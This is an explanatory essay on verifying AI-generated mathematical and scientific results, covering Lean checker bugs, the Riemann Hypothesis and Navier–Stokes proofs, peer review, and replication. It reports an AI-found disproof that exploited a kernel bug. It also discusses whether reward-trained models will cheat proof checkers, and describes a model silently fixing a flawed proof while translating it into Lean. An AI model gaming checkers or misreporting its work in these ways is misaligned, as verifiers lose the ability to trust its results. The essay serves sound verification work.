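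The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was missing a check in its handling of one kind of definition. Part of the definition was dropped before the kernel checked it, so the kernel did not detect that this part made no sense. An earlier stage of Lean catches such errors, so ordinary use would not have exposed the bug, but the disproof bypassed that stage. The bug was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic.

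On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long disproof to a small proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. This showed that the problem lay in the kernel, not in Collatz's procedure. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. They warned in the release note (Lean, 2026) that the bug had also affected Comparator.

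Nanoda performed the check that the kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated gap, so it wrongly accepted an expression in the disproof that the kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported that gap, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the official approach to this kind of definition.

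In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on proof assistants, took the episode as a reason to doubt that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. Separate checkers need a full record of each proof, and he compares keeping one to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers an older design that keeps no such records and protects the kernel from the rest of the program.

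De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's article, contains evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. A later Lean release note confirmed that some bugs fixed around this time could fool Comparator unless an external checker also ran. These bugs came from deliberate searches, not from attempts to pass off false theorems as true, but they show that a second checker can catch what the kernel misses. Proof records also help when the author may be dishonest, because a verifier can check them on another machine without running any of the author's code.

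Two checkers with unrelated bugs offer less protection against a deliberate fake than against an honest mistake. An honest mistake passes both only if it happens to trigger a bug in each, while a faker can search for bugs in each and combine them, as in the Collatz disproof. Each extra checker still makes that search harder, as long as the verifier keeps all of them up to date.

People disagree about whether AI systems will cheat in this way without being asked. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Max bets that they will, arguing that companies want to use proof checkers as a source of rewards in training, and that training by reward consistently produces models that cheat. De Moura makes a similar prediction in his slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had seen no such case by December. The only examples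 he mentions in *Riemann con leche* (2026) are publicity stunts in which someone made an AI look sneaky. AI systems can clearly find these bugs, so a verifier has good reason to prepare for such an attack even though nobody has yet observed one.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

In August Breitner was already trying to build a checker that could not make this kind of mistake. The resulting checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every statement con-leche accepts as a statement about sets and shows that this statement is true. It therefore rules out both programming mistakes that would let a false statement through and flaws in the part of Lean's logic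 that con-leche accepts.

The proof assumes that set theory contains no contradictions. It covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns this code into a working program, so a compiler bug could still produce a wrong answer. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same procedure. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

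This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A kernel bug could in principle have let a defective version of that proof through. But con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it also had a fault that the theorem exploited. Since October, Lean has come with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a user can run all four with one command.

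### Three days with the Riemann Hypothesis

These tools faced a much larger test on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, but no conventional proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. Alpöge did not yet fully understand the argument either. Mint (2026) quotes him as publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Since nobody could confirm the result by following the argument, confidence in it had to come from checking the files.

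Eight days earlier, Buzzard had proposed asking four questions about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities adopted these as their criteria. Announcing a test in advance usually helps a faker, who can, for example, build a battery that survives only the two slow cycles required. It helps much less when the test covers every step of a proof, because the faker would have to find a bug in the checkers to pass.

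The first criterion needed people, since no program can decide what mathematicians mean. The zeta function accepts complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it is also 0 at infinitely many other points whose positions control how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these other points have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version reads, in words:

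For every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The "+ 1" is there because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. The formula excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so its authors could not have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same definitions to prove known theorems about prime numbers, and those proofs would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong. They mention another formal version of the hypothesis, by Gomes and Kontorovich, but had not tried to prove formally that it is equivalent to theirs. Confidence that Mathlib's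 statement matches Riemann's conjecture therefore rests on experts having read it carefully, which is manageable because the statement is a single line built on a well-used library.

Computers could check the remaining criteria. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a running log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the separate files in the library, had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the first day. He compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies byte by byte, in case someone had altered a definition. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

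Next, the community wrote a separate file that contained the intended theorems and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly these theorems. The file included the Riemann Hypothesis and four other theorems, among them a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. News reports called this version the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but that name can also refer to the hypothesis for a much wider family of functions, which the proof does not cover.

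To test the proof itself, the checkers used an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists every definition, theorem and proof term. The Lean and Mathlib communities call this file inert because it contains only data and nothing in it runs. Compiling Lean code from an unknown source, by contrast, is risky. When Buzzard examined Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because it could in theory have deleted all his files. Checking an export avoids this risk. The verifier also doesn't need to know how the export was produced, because if sound checkers accept it and the theorem at the end is the right one, that theorem has a proof.

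Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November gave these results.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted |
| Official kernel | The export | Still running |
| nanoda | The export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | The export | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted, after five needed a higher limit on computing steps |
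| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The export | Declined, because they did not support one definition in the proof |

A checker declines a proof when it meets something it was not built to handle, not when it finds an error, and Sutherland recorded those runs separately from rejections. By the time the communities issued their joint statement the next day, the programs that had checked the export included the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers. Dozens of people had also compiled the code themselves and obtained the same file.

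Claude's role in these checks deserves more attention than it received. Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If the only evidence had been a report from Claude that everything had passed, the result would have had no independent check. However, Sutherland published the export and a digital fingerprint of each file, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat the work. Nanoda is Bailey's program, and the official kernel is older than the model that wrote the proof. A fake proof would also have had to pass both of these checkers on dozens of people's machines.

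According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, Sutherland's log still listed some full replays as unfinished on the afternoon of 22 November, after the announcement. By then he had rebuilt the library in isolation, and Xataka reports that the result was identical byte for byte. He told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero".

That confidence seems justified for the theorem. Its statement fits in one line, several checkers written by different people accept the proof, and one of those checkers has itself been proved sound. Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explaining the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed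 it as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require more than a computer check.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge had not written a full paper that the Lean proof could differ from. OpenAI, however, released both a written proof and a Lean proof when it announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI claimed that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that Hales describes as blow-up "with forcing".

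Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not correspond. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate step about an operation called *N*, which measures how fast a function *F* changes in a particular direction. Undoing that operation gives a new function, *N*⁻¹*F*. The lemma limits how large the new function and its first *m* derivatives can be. A first derivative is a rate of change, a second derivative is the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. In the written proof, the limit depends on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but in the nearest theorem in the Lean code it depends on the first *m* + 5.

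The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both break *F* into waves, and undoing *N* can greatly enlarge the finer ones, so a proof needs enough derivatives of *F* to keep the total finite. For waves of fineness *k*, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives to get terms that shrink like 1/(1 + *k*)³, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets terms that shrink like 1/(1 + *k*)⁴. The extra derivative makes the Lean result weaker. A function with very fine, shallow ripples can have small derivatives up to order *m* + 4 and a huge one after that, and the Lean bound is then much looser than the paper's.

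Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in other parts of the code. They also describe a bound on the effect of pressure for which the Lean version has a different formula and proof, and includes a quantity that does not appear in the paper's bound. When they asked OpenAI's own model GPT-6 Astra to compare Lemma 8.6 with the code, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes. An AI can therefore help find such differences, at least when someone tells it where to look.

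Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's theorem. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, but they point out that an error in it could go undetected because Lean checked a different argument.

They demonstrate this with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra this "proof":

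*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and both factors are at least 0 when *x* ≥ −1, so *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.

The factorization is wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is wrong too, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. Without flagging the change, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which neither the square nor *x* + 1 can be negative. Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof the user submitted is still invalid.

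The model had to depart from the text to produce code that compiles, since Lean would have rejected a faithful translation. Asking an AI for code that compiles gives it an incentive to repair the argument without mentioning the repair. To test the written proof, a verifier has to ask for something else, such as a step-by-step translation that reports every point where the original fails.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can do faithful translation reliably in general. Mathematical prose contains ambiguities, and they prove that resolving them is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it for all programs. An expert can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did themselves, because the result concerns all possible texts. But it suggests that a verifier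 should not expect a future tool to make such comparisons unnecessary.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what people want to use. Someone who needs only the blow-up theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided that its statement and axioms pass the same tests as Alpöge's did. The Lean code does not establish the version of Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives, so it does not protect a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in new work. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

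## Independent review by experts

In peer review, experts in a field examine a result before others rely on it. Even when a proof checker has accepted a proof, reviewers still have to judge whether the AI solved the problem people cared about, whether somebody had already solved it, and whether anyone can understand the argument well enough to use it elsewhere.

These judgments can take longer than checking the logic. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave its mathematics agent Aletheia the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's built-in AI verifier passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them.

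| What the mathematicians found | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on target | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and accepted the other 63, though about four-fifths of those did not address the intended question. In a discussion of the study in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Myers similarly expected formalization to help separate the 137 from the 63, but not to help much in deciding whether an answer was interesting.

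Most of the 50 went wrong because nobody had told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses. It read technical terms in another legitimate sense, which often made the problem trivial. For Problem 75, Aletheia solved a nontrivial version that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then realized that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. Comparing the AI's statement with the original could not have revealed the error, because the original contained it too.

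*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 good answers do not amount to a success rate of 13 in 700. Some of them are solutions that Aletheia found in published papers, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really unsolved.

### Whether the result is new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions had already been published. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reported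 that the model had located published solutions to ten problems, which is useful but much less surprising.

Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether Aletheia's solutions were new than whether they were correct. At one stage they counted nine new solutions that Aletheia had found by itself, but after more searching and advice from outside experts, they counted five. Something very similar to Aletheia's answer to Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its writers don't seem to have noticed. Feng and colleagues looked through Aletheia's logs and concluded that it had not copied these answers directly, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

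One earlier paper is enough to show that a result isn't new, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a contributor with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one to this problem and failed. That is stronger evidence of novelty than a failed search by someone who has never found an earlier solution. Even a new solution can consist mostly of old ideas, though, and Feng and colleagues note that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human work.

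How much it matters that a result was already published depends on why someone wants it. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true should be pleased to learn that it was published in 1981, but someone who treats the theorem as evidence of what an AI can discover should discount it heavily.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used other people's recent ideas without citing them properly. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in the magazine's article, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that she had found very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited, and that this would be professional malpractice in a human who knew of them. A missing citation removes the easiest way for a reviewer to compare the new argument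 with one that people already understand, though it does not make the theorem false.

### Whether people can use the argument

A theorem can be true, relevant and new without teaching anyone much. Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians generally believed it, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University also complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones.

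Experts were much happier with an earlier OpenAI result, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős proposed a limit on how fast that number can grow with *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. Timothy Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the field's leading journal without hesitation. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) cites his verdict as a reason the claim did not rest on OpenAI's word. People who understand why number theory helps with this problem can try it on others. If they had only a computer's assurance that the limit was wrong, they could cite the fact but would have little idea what to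 do next.

A useful review therefore records how much the reviewer checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines the ten August results, calls for distinguishing between arguments the reviewer reconstructed, facts accepted from the literature, and questions that remain open. "Three experts approved the proof" could mean that each rebuilt it from scratch, or that each read the introduction and trusted the Lean code. In the second case, all three would miss the same mistake in the written argument.

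### How often reviewers reject AI results

In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems from their own research whose solutions they have not yet published, so an AI can't look up the answers. In February 2026 the organizers released ten problems and gave everyone about a week to solve them. The organizers did not grade the attempts, but other people soon did. Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense". OpenAI believed that six of its ten solutions were probably right, but mathematicians quickly pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI later changed its assessment of one attempt after experts criticized it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

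*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the next round, which the organizers made a formal test. Four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialists refereed each one. Nature reported in June that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The referees had found flaws in 13 of the 16 proofs that *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used to test automated checking. Those 16 left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, so 13 in 16 is not the failure rate for the whole round.

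By the third round, in October, the results depended mainly on which system had written the proof. Each of five systems had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems. According to the referees' scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil got nine right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems, so three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. A verifier should start with very different expectations of ProofCouncil and Humanize, even though a news report would describe both as "an AI system". It also wouldn't make sense to judge ProofCouncil by the failures of February's systems.

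Outside mathematics the evidence is thinner. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that other people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings. The original authors reviewed both write-ups and rejected them. These reviewers knew the questions unusually well, but they had spent months answering them their own way, which could make them harsh judges of a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the agents' logs so others can decide whether the verdicts were fair. The study can show how such research fails, but two papers are too few to estimate how often it does.

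### What reviewers miss

A rejection rate reflects only the errors that reviewers found, so a verifier also needs to know how many they missed to judge how reliable an approval is.

Disagreement among experts is one sign of trouble. Google DeepMind also entered First Proof in February and asked outside experts to judge its solutions. For five of the problems, every expert consulted thought the solution was correct. For another, five of the seven experts thought it was correct and two did not, so a verifier who asked only one of them could have received either verdict.

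Comparing two referees' lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one referee finds six errors in a long proof and another finds five, with three errors on both lists. The second referee found half of the first one's six errors. If the second referee also found half of all the errors, the total is about twice five, or ten. Together the referees found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, so they missed about two.

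This estimate is usually too low, because it assumes every error is equally easy to find. If both referees notice the same obvious slips and overlook the same subtle gap, their lists will match closely and the proof will seem to have no errors left. The method also works badly against a faker who chose an error that experts in the field tend to overlook. A verifier can get a better estimate by planting known errors, some of them subtle, in a copy of the proof and counting how many the referees catch.

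AI writing may make expert review harder. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a New York Times report that journal editors are complaining about a flood of plausible AI-generated papers whose errors mathematicians struggle to spot. The complaint is believable, but the editors can only describe errors that someone eventually caught. It also doesn't show whether fluent prose leads experts to read less carefully or AI systems make stranger mistakes than people do. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting the same error in a polished proof and a clumsy one, then giving the proofs to different referees.

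### What makes a reviewer independent

An honest, skilled reviewer can still provide weak evidence if the claimant controls which opinions reach the public. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of true results and 20% of false ones. If the verifier picks one reviewer and sees the report regardless of the verdict, approval multiplies the odds that the result is true by 4.5.

Suppose the AI company privately consults ten such reviewers, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes one favorable report. If the result is false, the chance that at least one of the ten approves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the result is true, at least one approval is almost certain. The published approval therefore multiplies the odds that the result is true by only about 1.1. The report is nearly worthless, even if all ten reviewers did their jobs properly, because the company could hide the other nine reports.

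The verifier can keep the company from selecting favorable reviewers or reports by choosing the reviewers, or having a neutral body choose them, and by insisting that every report be made public. Reviewers also need the right to publish an unfavorable finding without the company's permission. Neither their pay nor less visible rewards, such as another invitation or early access to the next model, should depend on the verdict. Reviewers need to see everything that might count against the result, including failed attempts and known gaps.

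First Proof comes fairly close to this arrangement. Its organizers, not the AI companies, set the problems and recruit anonymous referees. In the third round they also ran the systems themselves, so no company could polish an answer before submitting it. The DeepMind study was less independent, because the company's own team did much of the grading. But it followed the mathematician Terence Tao's advice to publish the number of failures, and reporting 137 failures alongside 13 successes makes its results more believable. Outside experts also helped reduce the count of successes.

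### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI tried another review arrangement for its largest claim in physics, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians have never been sure that the full theory makes sense without approximations. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. A solution must show that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that none of the particles it predicts is massless.

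OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes, included a proof of the existence part. Its models had written the proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page written proof. It asked David Gross, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form a group to examine it. Gross chose Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) notes that Jaffe also co-founded the Clay Institute.

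On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint, the five physicists had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but still withheld the 1,147-page written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They had therefore confirmed that a formal theorem matched a question in physics, but not that the written argument was correct. The Navier–Stokes case had shown that code and paper can differ.

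Critics objected that even the match between the result and the problem was doubtful. The problem's official description, which Jaffe wrote with the physicist Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the theory such as the mass gap. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved this excluded kind of existence.

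A proof of weak existence shows that a limit exists, but not which limit it is or whether there is only one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... stays between 0 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that we can select infinitely many of its terms that settle down to a limit. The odd-numbered terms settle on 0 and the even-numbered terms on 1. Physicists can similarly try to build Yang–Mills theory as the limit of a series of approximations. A commenter on Woit's blog explained that this might turn out to be a complicated way of constructing a theory in which particles never interact. A proof has to rule that out before anyone can call the limit Yang–Mills theory.

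OpenAI described its theories as interacting, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", so experts don't all share Woit's view. But Woit cites a specific sentence in the rules, and Witten's praise doesn't resolve that objection. It would be safer to say that OpenAI has a formally checked existence theorem than that it has solved half of the prize problem. Witten expects the other half, the mass gap, to take much longer. The existence proof built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

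Woit found a clearer mismatch elsewhere in the announcement. OpenAI also claimed a rigorous proof that a "unified completion of the Standard Model" exists. The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles and forces other than gravity. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit argues that the theory in the manuscript has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Even a perfect Lean proof about that theory would not make OpenAI's description of it correct. Expert reviewers can catch this sort of mistake quickly, but only if they can see the manuscript.

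The committee kept the pages private at first because it had not asked for OpenAI's claim and considered itself responsible for checking it carefully before distribution. Its members compared this to how moderators of an online archive screen papers before posting them. Reviewing a result first can stop a false proof from spreading, save other experts from wasting months on it, and give the reviewers time to credit earlier work.

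That was also a good argument for delaying the announcement. Instead, OpenAI announced the result while outsiders had no way to challenge it. A commenter on Woit's blog replied to the committee's comparison that it had acted more like moderators who post the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withhold the papers. Mathematicians quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* warned that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Woit added that only Jaffe had specialist knowledge of rigorous constructions of this kind, so most of the people best able to find a flaw were not involved.

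OpenAI could have combined review with openness, as it did the same day with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slowly computers must solve certain problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company asked a group of experts, including the people who first proposed the hypothesis, to explain the proof, and gave everyone else the AI's output at the same time. For physics, it let the committee decide when to publish.

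Leaving that decision to the committee made it more independent of OpenAI, but it also gave the members a reason to wait. OpenAI had said that the people in each group would receive credit for the explanations they wrote, and exclusive access gave the physicists a head start. This may not have influenced them, but a verifier can avoid the question by choosing reviewers who gain nothing from a delay.

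By 26 November the committee had released all 1,147 pages, acknowledging "a good deal of controversy about this decision". The secrecy had by then lost much of its purpose, because within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups had started using AI agents to turn it back into readable explanations. Secrecy is easier to justify when the details are dangerous, such as a method for making a pathogen more infectious. A verifier may then have to rely on a few people with private access, which makes it even more important who chose them.

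### More papers than reviewers

Five eminent physicists had about two weeks to review one result before giving their verdict. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Engadget reports that they cover 372 major problems and include both solutions and partial progress, so the release does not amount to 722 solved problems.

About 400 of the manuscripts came without Lean code, and by Buzzard's count the code in roughly 38 others did not state the main theorem. Someone therefore has to check the central claims of about 435 papers, either by reading them or by formalizing them afresh. The second round of First Proof used 30 experts for 39 submissions. At that rate, these papers would need more than 330 experts. Each expert would also need to know the paper's field, since a specialist in fluid equations can't easily referee a paper on prime numbers.

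DeepMind's team handled a smaller version of this problem by having mathematicians, mostly non-specialists, quickly narrow the 212 answers down to 27, which specialists then examined closely. This sorting saves specialists' scarce time but will probably discard some good answers. It suits a verifier who wants a few reliable results from a large pile, but not one who needs to know whether a particular result is right, because an early rejection may reflect only a hurried reading. AI critics might do some of the sorting, although Aletheia's built-in verifier had already passed all 137 flawed answers.

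OpenAI set up an independent mathematics advisory group in September to help with the review and release of its results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed a statement by 25 Fields medalists criticizing the AI companies. The group can give advice and publish its opinions. *A Modest Proposal* reports that it has called for companies to release details of how their AI systems obtained results, and it also asked for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. But it can't order a release, and NPR quotes OpenAI as ruling out any role for it in advising on the pace of the company's mathematical work. The group has no means of slowing the papers down if they keep arriving faster than people can read them.

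The Clay Institute responds to the pressure by waiting. It considers awarding a Millennium Prize only after a solution has appeared in a recognized publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute has awarded the prize for only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman solved in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. It awarded that prize in 2010. The wait gives other people time to teach the proof, simplify it and build on it, and any of these can expose a gap that a referee missed.

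Even two years can be too short for experts to find a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. A formal proof would have exposed it at once, so a long wait is less necessary when a theorem has a formal proof and experts have agreed on its statement. There is no such shortcut for a written argument, a research plan or a claim about what a theorem means for physics.

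## Replication, experiments and hidden tests

To establish that a new compound exists or that a drug helps patients, someone has to make the compound or treat the patients and measure what happens, because checking on paper can't establish either. Most software needs testing too, because few programs come with a proof that they do what their users want.

Suppose an AI tells a battery firm that an additive will make its cells last longer. Before testing it, the firm should write down how much longer the cells should last, under what conditions, and what result would count as a failure. The people running the test should have nothing to gain from either result, and they should not know which cells contain the additive. Some test conditions should be ones the AI could not have known about when it chose the additive. If these hand-made cells do well, the firm should test again at a larger scale,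 on a pilot line, before it changes its factory.

Each precaution guards against a different error. If the firm measures 20 unrelated properties and reports whichever one improves, a useless additive with a 5% chance of appearing to improve each property has a 64% chance of appearing to improve at least one. A technician who knows which cells contain the additive may blame a bad reading on the equipment and throw it out, but keep an equally bad reading from an ordinary cell. Testing under conditions the AI could not foresee guards against an additive chosen to suit the test.

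Even a careful laboratory can make the same mistake every time it runs an experiment, for instance by using a contaminated batch of solvent. Replication, in which another group repeats the experiment with its own materials and equipment, can expose such mistakes. Reanalysing the first group's data is cheaper, but it cannot reveal anything wrong with the samples.

### Forty-one new materials or none

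*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that used machine learning to plan experiments and interpret the results. According to Chemistry World, A-Lab ran for 17 days, did 21 experiments a day and reportedly made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. The chemist Robert Palgrave soon raised doubts about the results.

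Chemists usually identify a powder by X-ray diffraction, shining X-rays at it and recording the angles at which strong beams come out. These angles depend on the spacing between layers of atoms. In the predicted structures that A-Lab worked from, each element has its own fixed positions in a repeating pattern. In a real sample, two elements may share those positions at random. This hardly changes the spacing, so the strong beams look much the same. Often the only difference is that the ordered compound produces a few extra weak beams.

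In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's diffraction data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They judged about two-thirds of the compounds to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ones, and found that chemists had already reported most of the rest.

The A-Lab team later published a correction that lowered the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that the team had reported 40 successes and marked the other four inconclusive. According to Briefly's *Author Correction*, the team based the correction on a manual re-analysis of the diffraction patterns, which other scientists reviewed after publication.

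The counts of 36 and zero differ mostly because the two groups were counting different things. In the correction, "new" means new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues consider the disordered version a different material. The 36 successes offer some encouragement to a company that wants to know whether robots can make compounds from a list, but not to one that hoped to patent 41 new materials. Much of the argument would have been avoided if everyone had agreed on what "new" and "success" meant before the robots started.

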